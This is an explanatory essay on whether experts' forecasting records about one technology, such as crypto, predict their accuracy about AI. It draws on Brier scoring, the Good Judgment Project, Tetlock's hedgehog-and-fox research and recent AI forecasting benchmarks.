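# Do expert track records in one technology predict accuracy about another?

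## What would it mean for a track record to carry over?

People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) often judge a speaker by their past predictions about another technology. The usual comparison is cryptocurrency, whose boom ended in a crash, though the dot-com bust and self-driving cars also come up. The most common argument is that nobody should listen to a person on AI if that person was wrong about crypto. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* makes a version of this argument against the technology journalist Casey Newton. Newton admitted in late 2022 that the crypto skeptics were right, and later said he regretted trying to keep an open mind, since much of what he had written was irrelevant or dealt with things on which people lost money. The article cites that admission and argues that his AI coverage shows the same bias toward the industry's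 own account.

The reverse argument gives credit to people who were right. In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble* (2025), Ed Zitron, a writer who regards the AI boom as a bubble, asks readers not to dismiss him as a contrarian and lists the bubbles he has attacked since 2021. They include NFTs (tradable certificates of ownership for digital items) and the crypto exchange FTX, which he criticized some months before it failed, though less clearly than he would have liked. Audiences expect this kind of consistency. In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, Molly White reports that people who knew her as a crypto critic were surprised to hear her call AI tools useful. Track records are also used against people who fear AI. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's older, failed beliefs about technology as a reason to doubt his warnings of catastrophe.

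Some versions of the argument concern honesty more than foresight. In June 2023 Castor and Gerard, who had been writing about crypto, described AI as the same grift, often with the same grifters. If the same promoters did move from crypto to AI, that is a reason to distrust their sales talk, regardless of anyone's skill at forecasting. The other versions depend on the rarely stated premise that accuracy on one technology predicts accuracy on another. The extent to which it does is called transfer. A person's crypto predictions are useful evidence about their AI predictions if transfer is high, but irrelevant if it is close to zero.

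Testing the premise requires a person's full track record, meaning all their past predictions whose outcomes are known. A list of only hits, like Zitron's, or only misses, like an opponent's list of someone's blunders, is not enough. Even with a full list, people can disagree about which predictions were correct when the predictions are in words. According to Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86 percent accuracy on a set of predictions of which only 7 percent were correct.

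### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking each participant for the probability that some event will happen by a deadline, under a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether it did. The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25.

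Many tournament papers use an older form of the score, which adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, including "no", and runs from 0 to 2. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a forecaster who puts 75 percent on an outcome that occurs. The older form gives (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Counting only the gap for the event gives half that, 0.0625.

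Squaring the error rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest exactly when q = p. Overstating and understating confidence therefore both worsen the score on average.

An invented example shows what the score measures. Two commentators forecast whether each of four companies will have a working product on sale within a year. One is a skeptic, who expects less from the technology than most people do, and the other is a booster, who expects more. Only company A succeeds.

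| Company | Outcome | Skeptic's probability | Squared gap | Booster's probability | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| B | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| C | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| D | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.19** | | **0.22** |

The skeptic wins narrowly, but each forecaster was better at a different skill. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The skeptic said 20 percent each time and one event in four occurred, which is about as close as four events allow; the booster's probabilities averaged over 60 percent. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The booster did well on this, giving company A the highest number, while the skeptic gave every company the same number and so showed no discrimination.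 The skeptic had in effect guessed the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a class of similar cases. The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored political experts on calibration and discrimination separately (Kokotajlo 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*).

Suppose both commentators now give the same four probabilities for four companies in a second technology, where the first three succeed and only the last fails. The skeptic's score worsens from 0.19 to 0.49, and the booster's improves from 0.22 to 0.12, though neither commentator has changed. Low probabilities suited the first field because most ventures there failed, and they did badly in the second because most succeeded. A record made up entirely of correctly identified bubbles raises the same worry, since it could belong to someone with fine judgment or to someone who expects every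 new technology to flop.

### What goes into a score

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, use one-on-one basketball to distinguish performance from skill. The final score measures how the players performed that day. A rematch would almost certainly have a different score, and a new opponent would change it further, even though each player's ability stayed the same. In classical test theory, an observed score is a person's true level plus error (X = T + E).

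Two terms are too few for studying transfer. A Brier score reflects at least four things: general skill, knowledge of the subject, the difficulty of the questions, and luck. These do not add up as neatly as the equation suggests, because knowledge matters more on some questions than on others, but it is still useful to separate them, since changing subject affects them differently.

General skill is what a forecaster brings to any question, such as comfort with probabilities or readiness to revise a forecast when news arrives. Mellers and colleagues measured some of it with tests unrelated to world politics, the subject of the forecasts they studied. Their 743 participants took part in a two-year tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Accuracy was measured with Brier scores, which are lower for better forecasts. The scores correlated at −0.22 with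 a combined measure of intelligence, at −0.10 with a test of open-minded thinking, and at −0.17 with training in probabilistic reasoning, which the researchers assigned at random.

Knowledge of the subject mattered about as much as intelligence. A combined measure of political knowledge also had a correlation of −0.22. One of the tournament's questions asked whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. Someone who had read that most members favored recognition might have thought it imminent. Someone who knew the institution would also have known that the permanent members of the Security Council have many ways to delay a vote. Such knowledge makes a person better at forecasting questions like this one, but it doesn't help with a question about battery prices.

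A forecaster's raw score depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as the forecaster's skill. Tournament participants chose which questions to answer, so they could score better by picking easy ones. Mellers and colleagues therefore standardized the scores within each question, comparing people only with others who had answered it. Himmelstein and colleagues found that forecasts also grew steadily more accurate as the deadline approached, much as picking the World Series winner gets easier once the playoffs have eliminated most of the teams. Commentators choose both what to predict and when, but their scores usually can't be adjusted for difficulty or timing because nobody else has made a numerical forecast about the same claim.

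Recent tests of AI systems as forecasters show roughly how large these effects can be, because the same systems answer questions in every field. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), the systems' average on an accuracy index where higher is better ranged from 49.1 on culture to 63.2 on health. Scores also vary with the kind of question. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), models scored 0.481 at predicting when advances in AI would arrive and only 0.198 for chemistry. When asked whether an advance would happen at all, they were close to chance in every field, with between 46.4 and 51.6 percent correct. These gaps reflect both the difficulty of the questions and what the systems happen to know, and they concern machines. Still, they show that a score is hard to interpret without knowing what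 the questions were.

Luck also affects scores, and a single event can reverse a ranking. If company B in the invented case above had also released its product in time, the skeptic would have scored 0.34 and the booster 0.17, and their ranking would have flipped. Over many questions, luck tends to even out. The participants studied by Mellers and colleagues attempted 121 questions on average, and the internal consistency of their scores (Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who do well on some questions do well on the others) was 0.88. After only 25 questions had closed, the researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, and the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart over the rest of the tournament. Those figures exclude the top 2 percent, the "superforecasters", whom the project had moved to elite teams.

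Shorter track records are less predictive. In the first season that Himmelstein and colleagues analyzed, participants answered about 14 questions on average, and their accuracy in the first half of the season correlated with their accuracy in the second at between 0.36 and 0.40 when measured the same way in both halves. A commentator remembered for one call on crypto and another on self-driving cars has a record of only two predictions. Reading the reasons behind the calls helps a little, but as Luu points out, a person can be right every time for entirely wrong reasons, or reason sensibly and still be wrong.

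When an expert moves to an unfamiliar subject, only general skill can carry over. Knowledge of the old subject no longer applies, the new questions may be easier or harder, and past luck has no bearing on new predictions. An AI researcher who misjudged crypto may have known little about it, in which case the mistake is weak evidence about the researcher's views on AI. But subjects overlap, so an expert may already know something relevant to the new one. Someone who learned from the crypto years how investors behave in a boom can apply that knowledge to the finances of AI companies. A crypto record should therefore count for more in a dispute over whether AI investment will pay off than in one over what AI systems will be able to do.

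### Three distances of transfer

A track record carries over most easily to new questions on the same subject, because the forecaster's knowledge still applies as well as their skill. *The AI people have been right a lot* gives an example. Matthews wrote in 2015 that worry about AI was a distraction for people trying to do good, but now considers that plainly wrong and has come to trust the people who took AI seriously back then far more. This inference from AI to AI requires far fewer assumptions than the inference from crypto. But foreseeing that a technology will matter doesn't require knowing how it will affect economic growth, and Matthews is still extremely skeptical by default of forecasts of 30 percent yearly growth.

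A longer step is for a track record to carry over to a new subject with the same kind of question. Mellers and colleagues sorted their questions by region, format and how long they stayed open. People who did well on one region tended to do well on others, and the same was true across formats and durations. A single underlying factor accounted for a large share of the differences. This is good evidence that some skill is general, but all the questions were about political and economic events and had clear rules and deadlines. They stayed open for an average of 109 days.

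The largest extrapolation is to a new technology with a different kind of question and a longer horizon, such as from "will Moody's downgrade Greece's debt by November 30?" to "will AI do most office work within fifteen years?" Kokotajlo notes that the tournament's questions generally looked more than a month but less than a year ahead, and concludes that the results don't directly show how predictable long-range AI developments are. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy declined toward chance at about five years out. When all forecasters are close to chance, their ranking is mostly luck.

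Kokotajlo nonetheless thinks the habits of the best forecasters look like general truth-finding skills rather than tricks for short-term geopolitics, because world politics is a varied field and forecasters who were accurate on some of its questions tended to be accurate on others. This is a fair reason to expect some transfer over the longest step, but it doesn't show how much, because the correlation comes from questions with short deadlines.

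Most of the evidence on forecasting skill covers the two shorter steps, while arguments about AI usually depend on the longest one. This is partly because forecasting questions often take months or years to resolve. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) gives this delay as the reason for trying to spot skilled forecasters with short mental tests. A fifteen-year question asked today won't count toward anyone's track record until the 2040s.

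## Does forecasting skill in one subject predict skill in another?

Much of what researchers know about forecasting skill comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers started in 2011. They wanted to learn whether some people are naturally better at prediction than others, and whether anything could improve people's predictions. The project won the IARPA tournament, in which five academic teams competed. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) report in *Superforecasting* that by 2015 the tournament had recruited more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions.

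### How the project chose its superforecasters

After each season, the project ranked its volunteers by accuracy, regardless of credentials, and named the top 2 percent superforecasters. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes the method as a single measure, a person's rank after about nine months and more than 100 questions. The superforecasters worked together in elite teams the next season.

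People who forecast well one year usually did so again the next. In the figures most often cited, forecasters' accuracy in successive years had a correlation of 0.65, and about 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status. Kokotajlo takes both figures from a page of *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, not from the project's papers. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) uses them to rule out luck. If a thousand chimps picked shares at random, one would be likely to pick a huge winner, but nobody would expect the same chimp to do it again.

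The 70 percent figure is the harder of the two to interpret. If scores followed a bell curve and correlated at 0.65 from year to year, only about 27 percent of one year's top 2 percent would reach the top 2 percent again, because finishing that high usually takes luck as well as skill. So many more probably kept their status partly because they now had better teammates. Mellers and colleagues found that working in a team correlated at −0.30 with Brier scores, a stronger link than intelligence had. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the superforecasters defied regression toward the mean two years in a row and treats the elite teams as part of the winning strategy. The superforecasters' later scores therefore reflect this help as well as their initial ability. The 0.65 correlation is a better guide to how well an ordinary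 forecaster's record holds up.

Practice probably contributed too. Results on a test of abstract pattern recognition correlated at −0.22 with forecasting scores on the tournament's first 50 questions but only −0.10 with scores on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues had predicted that the correlation would weaken if practice could make up for differences in intelligence. Some of what the forecasters practiced, such as checking the news and revising an estimate before a deadline, may not help much with a fifteen-year forecast.

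IARPA chose questions on varied topics, including a North Korean nuclear test, the next president of Taiwan, an outbreak of bird flu in China and Greece's credit rating. The scoring also rewarded breadth. Forecasters who skipped a question received the average score of the others in their group, so someone who did very well on Korea and skipped everything else would have finished near the middle. Superforecasters had therefore already done well on many topics, which makes their continued success across topics less surprising than a specialist's would be.

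### Why a stable score doesn't prove transfer

A person's overall score can be perfectly stable even if skill doesn't transfer at all. Suppose half the questions in a tournament concern elections and half concern oil prices, with so many of each that luck averages out, and that skill at elections (E) is unrelated to skill at oil (O). Each forecaster's overall score is (E + O)/2. If everyone has the same two abilities the next year, they get the same overall scores, so the correlation between years is 1 even though the correlation between election and oil scores is 0.

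Measuring whether forecasting skill transfers between subjects requires separate scores for each subject. Mellers and colleagues came closest to doing this with their comparison of world regions, but the regions shared much of the same subject matter. For example, knowing how governments delay votes or how rating agencies behave is useful in both Europe and Latin America. Kokotajlo describes accuracy on some questions as "highly correlated" with accuracy on others, but the passage he quotes in support gives no coefficients.

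Luck can also make transfer look weaker than it is. A score's reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that comes from skill rather than luck. Under the usual assumptions, the correlation between scores in two subjects equals the correlation between the skills multiplied by √(r₁ × r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores. If skill were fully general but each score had a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be only 0.5. Transfer could therefore be substantial even if scores based on a handful of questions in each subject have a low correlation.

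### Predicting accuracy from earlier scores and from tests

Himmelstein and colleagues used a later IARPA tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, to examine how much researchers can learn from people's earlier records beyond what they learn from testing them. Their data from the first season, in 2018, covered 326 active volunteers and 188 geopolitical questions. For the second, in 2019, they recruited 547 paid workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each worker answered about 55 of 398 questions. Participants in both seasons first took tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge.

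The tests and personal details such as age and education accounted for 14 percent of the differences in accuracy between people in the first season and 11 percent in the second. Past performance became the stronger predictor once 20 questions had closed. After 80 questions in the first season, models that combined a person's record with the tests and personal details accounted for 34 to 57 percent of the differences in accuracy on later questions.

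That range came from different ways of scoring the same record. Averaging people's scores, after adjusting for how hard each question was, gave the lowest figure. The highest came from item response theory, a method developed for educational tests. It gives more weight to questions that separate strong forecasters from weak ones, and the researchers' version also accounted for how early people made each forecast. In the second season, the models reached between 41 and 53 percent only after 200 questions.

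When fewer than 40 questions had closed in the first season, the number of forecasts a person had made predicted later accuracy better than their estimated ability did, partly because some people kept returning to questions to update their answers. A commentator who follows one industry every day may not put the same work into another.

The study is less informative about the value of knowledge because its political quiz was unreliable. The quiz's internal consistency was 0.44 in the first season and zero in the second, so a person's score on some questions barely predicted their score on the rest.

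Himmelstein also led the development of a test meant to replace months of forecasting. According to the blog Telling the Future, whose author took part in the Good Judgment Project, it takes around 100 questions to reliably tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones. The test combines a few real forecasting questions with short puzzles. In some, people continue a pattern or revise a probability when new evidence arrives. Others test whether people are misled by numbers, such as thinking that 9 in 100 is a better chance than 1 in 10, or whether they can apply a rule for choosing between options.

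An early version of the test explained more than 60 percent of the variation in forecasting performance, and the puzzles alone explained about 40 percent. The latest version, described in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, takes an hour and explains 75 percent of the variance in accuracy "about a wide variety of events" (a correlation of about 0.87). Sensitivity to base rates and skill at revising probabilities predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. The top 20 percent of test takers forecast about as accurately as known superforecasters, but a third of the superforecasters didn't score above the 75th percentile on the test.

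The puzzle results are good evidence that part of forecasting skill is general, because continuing a number sequence requires no knowledge of world affairs. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* adds some support, because it found useful cognitive tests in two independent groups of forecasters. But neither the 75 percent nor Himmelstein and colleagues' 57 percent is a correlation between accuracy in one subject and accuracy in another. The first pools many kinds of events, and the second comes entirely from geopolitical questions. Himmelstein and colleagues list this as a shortcoming and say it is an open question how well their results would generalize to other domains.

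### What carries over in people's reasoning

A forecaster's written reasons may be a better guide to accuracy in a new subject than their past accuracy score, because good reasoning looks much the same across subjects. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, tested this with 55,463 explanations from the Good Judgment Project. They had a language model check each explanation for sixty patterns, such as using statistics on past cases or reducing a complicated situation to one cause. They chose patterns that don't depend on the topic and combined the results into a single quality score.

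A forecaster's average quality score correlated at 0.51 with accuracy over a season, compared with 0.39 for older methods of text analysis. For individual forecasts the correlation was only 0.19, since a well-argued forecast can easily turn out wrong. The researchers then applied the same scoring formula to an independent forecasting study, using data collected after the language model's knowledge cutoff so that the model couldn't have memorized the outcomes. The correlations fell only slightly, to 0.46 for forecasters and 0.16 for individual forecasts.

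The signs of good reasoning in one set of forecasts also identified accurate forecasters in another, which is encouraging for anyone judging a speaker who has no record on a subject. However, the study didn't follow the same people from one subject to another, so it didn't directly test transfer. The scores were better at identifying people likely to do badly than at identifying the very best. When a forecaster's accuracy from the previous year was available, it predicted the next year's accuracy better than the explanations did.

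Without such a tool, readers can easily overestimate the reliability of a long, detailed essay on AI. Human ratings of the explanations correlated at 0.62 with a measure of length, but length had essentially no relation to whether a given forecast was accurate. On the same sample, the human ratings correlated with forecasters' accuracy at 0.40, compared with 0.50 for the language model's scores.

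In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) studied the language of forecasts in two fields. On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, the 500 most accurate users expressed uncertainty more often than the 500 least accurate and referred more to past events. For company earnings, the study compared the language of the same stock analysts' accurate and inaccurate forecasts. It did not test whether accuracy in one industry predicts accuracy in another. Analysts who cover several industries would be ideal for such a test, since they make many dated, numerical predictions in each one.

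### Generalists against specialists

Another approach is to compare people who are good at forecasting in general with specialists in the specialists' own field. If the generalists do as well, general skill and some reading must be making up for their lack of specialist knowledge. A review by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, covered all the comparisons they could find, and they were surprised by how few there were. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. An unpublished extension of one study, the only one to compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, found that the forecasters had an advantage of about 3 percent. In other studies, the experts had goals besides accuracy or were too few to produce a good combined forecast.

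*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a study with a similar result, in which superforecasters and academics who studied development aid predicted the effects of aid programs. Their best guesses were about equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference. The superforecasters did better when asked for a range that would contain the true effect, which suggests that they had a better sense of how wrong they might be. The essay cites these results as a reason to trust superforecasters over experts on the risk of biological catastrophe, but it calls the evidence scant and says aid programs are "a far cry" from catastrophes over the next century.

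These results are much more modest than the best-known claim about superforecasters, that they beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30 percent. Slate Star Codex and some academic papers have repeated versions of this claim. When technicalities and colleagues checked the underlying study, they found that it had no group of only superforecasters. The winning forecast came from a formula that combined forecasts from a broader selection of the project's forecasters. The formula gave more weight to those with better records, more expertise and better test results, then pushed the combined probability closer to 0 or 100 percent. When both sides used a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast, they did about equally well. A simple average of the project's forecasters was notably worse than the analysts' forecast.

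It is also unclear whether the analysts were forecasting within their specialties. A reader who had co-written a paper on government forecasting pointed out in a comment on the review that intelligence analysts tend to specialize, while the questions covered the whole world. An expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the ruble. If so, the study mostly compared two groups of people working outside their fields.

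Even a perfectly fair contest between superforecasters and doctors leaves out the most important comparison for transfer, which is between superforecasters and ordinary forecasters on the same medical questions. A tie with the doctors would show that credentials aren't essential, but not how much of the superforecasters' advantage over ordinary forecasters carried over from politics to medicine. If ordinary forecasters also tied with the doctors, the superforecasters' record in politics would not have predicted any advantage in medicine.

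Misha Yagudin, one of the reviewers, reports that his team beat a team of designated top forecasters in a different tournament, CSET Foretell, run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. His team's relative Brier score was four times better. This is a single case reported by a member of the winning team, but it shows that forecasters picked for their ability don't win every tournament.

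The comparisons suggest that expertise in a subject does not guarantee good forecasts about it. Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed more than 40 measures used to identify skilled forecasters and sorted them into five groups, ranked roughly by how well they predict skill. Past accuracy ranked first, followed by agreement with other forecasters, behavior such as frequent updating, intelligence and thinking style, and finally expertise, which included knowledge tests, education and publications. This order comes mainly from tournaments on world affairs, where anyone can read up on a question before answering. It may not apply to a technical field where the important facts are hard for an outsider to find or understand.

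### AI programs as a cleaner test

Comparing AI forecasting programs avoids several problems that make comparisons of human forecasters hard to interpret. The same program can answer hundreds or thousands of questions in every subject. Researchers can give all programs identical questions on the same date, so no program scores better because it had easier questions or more recent news. They can also control what information each program has access to.

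*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, published in October 2026, tested eight AI models on 287 questions in nine subjects. The models answered as of July 1, 2026, using only information published before then. The benchmark's accuracy index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 50.

A simple equation helps to separate the possible reasons for differences between subjects. The score of program i in subject j is

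S = m + aᵢ + dⱼ + fᵢⱼ + e

where m is the overall average, aᵢ is the program's general skill, dⱼ is how easy the subject is, fᵢⱼ is how much better or worse the program does in that subject than its general skill would suggest, and e is luck. Transfer is high when differences in a are large compared with f. Averaging all eight programs within a subject mostly reveals d, so the gap between culture, the lowest-scoring subject, and health, the highest, is mainly about the questions. It would be there even if the best program on culture were also the best on health.

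A subject's difficulty depends partly on how often the answer is yes. A forecaster who knew the final share of yes answers, y, and gave that probability every time would have a Brier score of y(1 − y) without being able to tell one question from another. The table compares this hypothetical forecaster's score with the programs' average in the two subjects with the lowest scores and the one with the highest.

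| Subject | Questions | Share answered yes | Index for always stating that share | AI programs' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 16 | 69% | 53.6 | 49.1 |
| Weather | 13 | 69% | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Health | 24 | 62% | 51.6 | 63.2 |

The programs' high score on health clearly came from something other than the base rate. On culture and weather, they would have done better by giving the same well-chosen number for every question. In technology, where 78 percent of the answers were yes, that method would have scored 58.4, so an optimist could have built a good record on those questions without knowing much about technology.

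Letting the programs search the news and the web helped in some subjects but not in others. It raised their average accuracy by 6.3 points in technology and 4.0 in health, but lowered it by 0.7 in geopolitics. Every program became less accurate in at least one subject. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, gained 5.8 points overall, more than any other program, but lost 4.8 in geopolitics. The benchmark's creators think searching may have hurt in geopolitics because most of what the programs found was commentary and rival predictions. The geopolitics set had only 15 questions, so a few surprising outcomes could account for much of the decline.

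Searching also reduced the advantage of programs that already knew more. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate of the eight programs without search, but dropped to fourth with search, when it read less than one page per question. Across the programs, the gain from searching was closely related to the number of pages read (a rank correlation of 0.83) and only weakly related to accuracy without search (0.24). This fits the similar results of generalists and health professionals, because reading can make up for a lack of background knowledge when the relevant facts are public.

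*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) provides stronger evidence that rankings can reverse from one subject to another. It asked language models to forecast how a series of past numbers would continue. When the models saw only the numbers, the more capable ones tended to do worse. They still did worse when told that a series came from a period of hyperinflation, but they did better when told that it showed COVID-19 figures for a particular country.

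When the researchers asked the models directly about the hyperinflation episodes, they identified the crisis correctly in 46 of 48 cases, so lack of knowledge wasn't the cause. One model's forecast of Brazil's inflation in the late 1980s mentioned that a currency reform could stop it, but still followed the trend. Human experts can make the same mistake when they know how past booms ended but leave that out of their forecast for the current one.

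The kind of question can matter more than the field. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, models did poorly in every field at proposing the approaches that later led to advances, earning less than half of the available points even in biology, their best field. They did poorly at this even in fields where they were fairly good at predicting when an advance would come. A model's good record at predicting timing would therefore have been a poor guide to its other forecasts in the same field.

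These results can't be applied directly to people, because a language model's strengths depend on its training data and may be grouped differently from a person's. The October 2026 benchmark also doesn't include the correlations between subjects that would measure transfer. With eight programs and as few as 13 questions in a subject, they would be mostly noise. But its creators plan to release the questions and code, and their system can write new questions for any past date covered by their news archive. Researchers could use it to test more programs on several hundred questions in each subject, then check whether the programs that do best on health also do best on technology.

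## What did the research on hedgehogs and foxes find?

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported how accurately human experts made forecasts inside and outside their own fields. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes this work as the first large-scale forecasting exercise in geopolitics. Tetlock's book is best known for its finding that foxes, who combine many partial ideas, forecast better than hedgehogs, who reason from one big idea. If a person's style of thinking affects their accuracy, that effect could carry over from one technology to another.

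### How Tetlock tested the experts

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. They averaged more than 12 years' experience in their specialties, according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). They made forecasts between 1987 and 2003, mostly about events one, three or five years away.

Each question had three possible outcomes, as Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. For example, a government might lose its position at the next election, keep it or strengthen it. Economic growth might be below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or above 3.25 percent. Experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10.

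Published counts of the forecasts range from 28,000 to 82,361. The larger figure is the book's total and counts every probability an expert gave. At three probabilities per question, that is about 27,450 answers, or about 97 per expert, a far longer record than most commentators have.

To measure thinking style, Tetlock asked the experts whether they agreed with a series of statements about how they thought. He used factor analysis, a method for finding answers that tend to go together, to decide how much each statement should count. *Quiz* turns his weights into points so that readers can test themselves, and it gives seven points to a statement about the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's division of thinkers into hedgehogs and foxes. Each person's score is a position on a scale, and most people fall between the extremes. The experts' scores depend on how they described themselves, which may differ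 from how they reasoned when forecasting.

### What the scores showed

The experts often did worse than a rule that gave all three outcomes the same probability, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. They also usually did worse than simple rules that projected past trends forward, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*.

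Overconfidence alone could have made the experts lose to equal probabilities, even if they knew something about the outcomes. Suppose an expert always puts 80 percent on one outcome and 10 percent on each of two others. On the older form of the Brier score, the expert gets 0.06 when the favored outcome happens and 1.46 when it doesn't. Giving each outcome one third always scores 0.67, so the expert has to be right about 57 percent of the time to beat that rule. An expert who is right half the time does better than guessing, which would be right only a third of the time, but still loses to the rule with a score of 0.76.

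The experts in the book had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Many people remember the book as showing that experts forecast no better than chimps throwing darts, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, say that it did not show this and that reviewers often exaggerated how poorly the experts did.

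Specialists had little advantage in their own fields. In *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand quotes Tetlock's conclusion that there was no reason to think contributors to top journals read emerging situations better than journalists or attentive newspaper readers. The experts also couldn't tell where their knowledge would help. Their ratings of how relevant their expertise was correlated only weakly with calibration (0.09), and the correlation wasn't statistically significant.

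Those results are about the average specialist, but for transfer it matters more whether the experts who did best in their own specialties also did best outside them. Atanasov and Himmelstein report from Tetlock's data that experts' scores inside and outside their specialties correlated at 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination. This is much more direct evidence of transfer than a stable overall score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the better calibrated of two experts inside their specialties has about a 63 percent chance of also being better calibrated outside them. For discrimination, the chance is about 60 percent. Luck weakens such correlations, so the underlying skills probably carry over somewhat better than this, though all the questions were about politics and economics.

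Skill carried over better from short-range questions to long-range ones, with correlations of 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination. This gives some support for judging long forecasts by short ones, although most of the project's questions looked no more than five years ahead.

Thinking style distinguished better forecasters from worse ones more consistently than anything else Tetlock examined. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of one of his talks (2007), forecasters did equally well whether they were conservative or liberal, optimistic or pessimistic. Collins reports in *Expert Political judgment* that foxes beat hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the correlation between being a fox and being well calibrated as 0.35 in one place and 0.30 in another. On either figure, thinking style accounts for only about a tenth of the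 variation in calibration, and even the foxes did worse than the simple rules.

The tie between optimists and pessimists comes from many unrelated events, some of which turned out well and others badly. On a single technology, one side may be mostly right, so the tie doesn't show that skeptics and boosters of AI deserve equal trust.

LeCompte reports that the hedgehogs in *Expert Political Judgment* also predicted too much change. Yet Tschoegl and Armstrong note that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts differed little from the average of the foxes'. Both can be true if some hedgehogs expected a boom where others expected a collapse, so that their errors canceled out. An individual hedgehog could then be a poor guide even though the group's average was reasonable.

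Famous experts did worse than obscure ones. Tetlock asked the experts how often they advised policymakers, consulted for government or business, and gave interviews. Their answers had a correlation of 0.33 with overconfidence, and a count of their media mentions had a correlation of 0.26. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the book's first chapter, Tetlock suggests this is because the media want pundits with the tenacity to win ideological fights, while good judgment requires a willingness to accept ambiguity and admit mistakes. The correlation doesn't show whether confident people become famous or fame makes people confident. Either way, the people whose old predictions come up in arguments about AI are nearly all well known, so they may be more overconfident than experts in general.

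### Why hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own field

Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts about the subjects they knew best. Tetlock's description of them, which Kokotajlo quotes, suggests why. Hedgehogs stretch their one big idea to explain new things, lose patience with people who don't see it, and consider themselves good forecasters, at least over the long term. Knowing a lot about a subject gives them more facts that seem to support the idea and more ways to explain away those that don't, which makes them more confident but not necessarily more accurate.

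A distant deadline makes the overconfidence more costly. The expected Brier score of someone who says q when the true probability is p can be rewritten as

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is uncertainty that nobody can avoid, and the second is the penalty for being wrong about the probability. Suppose a hedgehog's theory predicts that a government will fall, and the hedgehog always gives this a 70 percent chance. A fox says 50 percent when the signs of trouble are recent, but only 30 percent for a date ten years away, because most governments of that kind survive. If the true chance is 60 percent on the near question and 20 percent on the distant one, both forecasters have an expected score of 0.25 on the near question, but on the distant one the hedgehog's is 0.41 and the fox's is 0.17. The hedgehog's theory may have been useful for predicting the near future, but the hedgehog trusted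 it just as much for a distant date, when it was no longer a useful guide.

Specialist knowledge can still help over long periods. Tetlock and colleagues revisited forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. They counted people as specialists if they had postgraduate training in a relevant discipline and saw the topic as central to their professional identity. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time for borders than for nuclear weapons. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think, so the study is better evidence that the specialists' advantage varies by topic than of how large it was.

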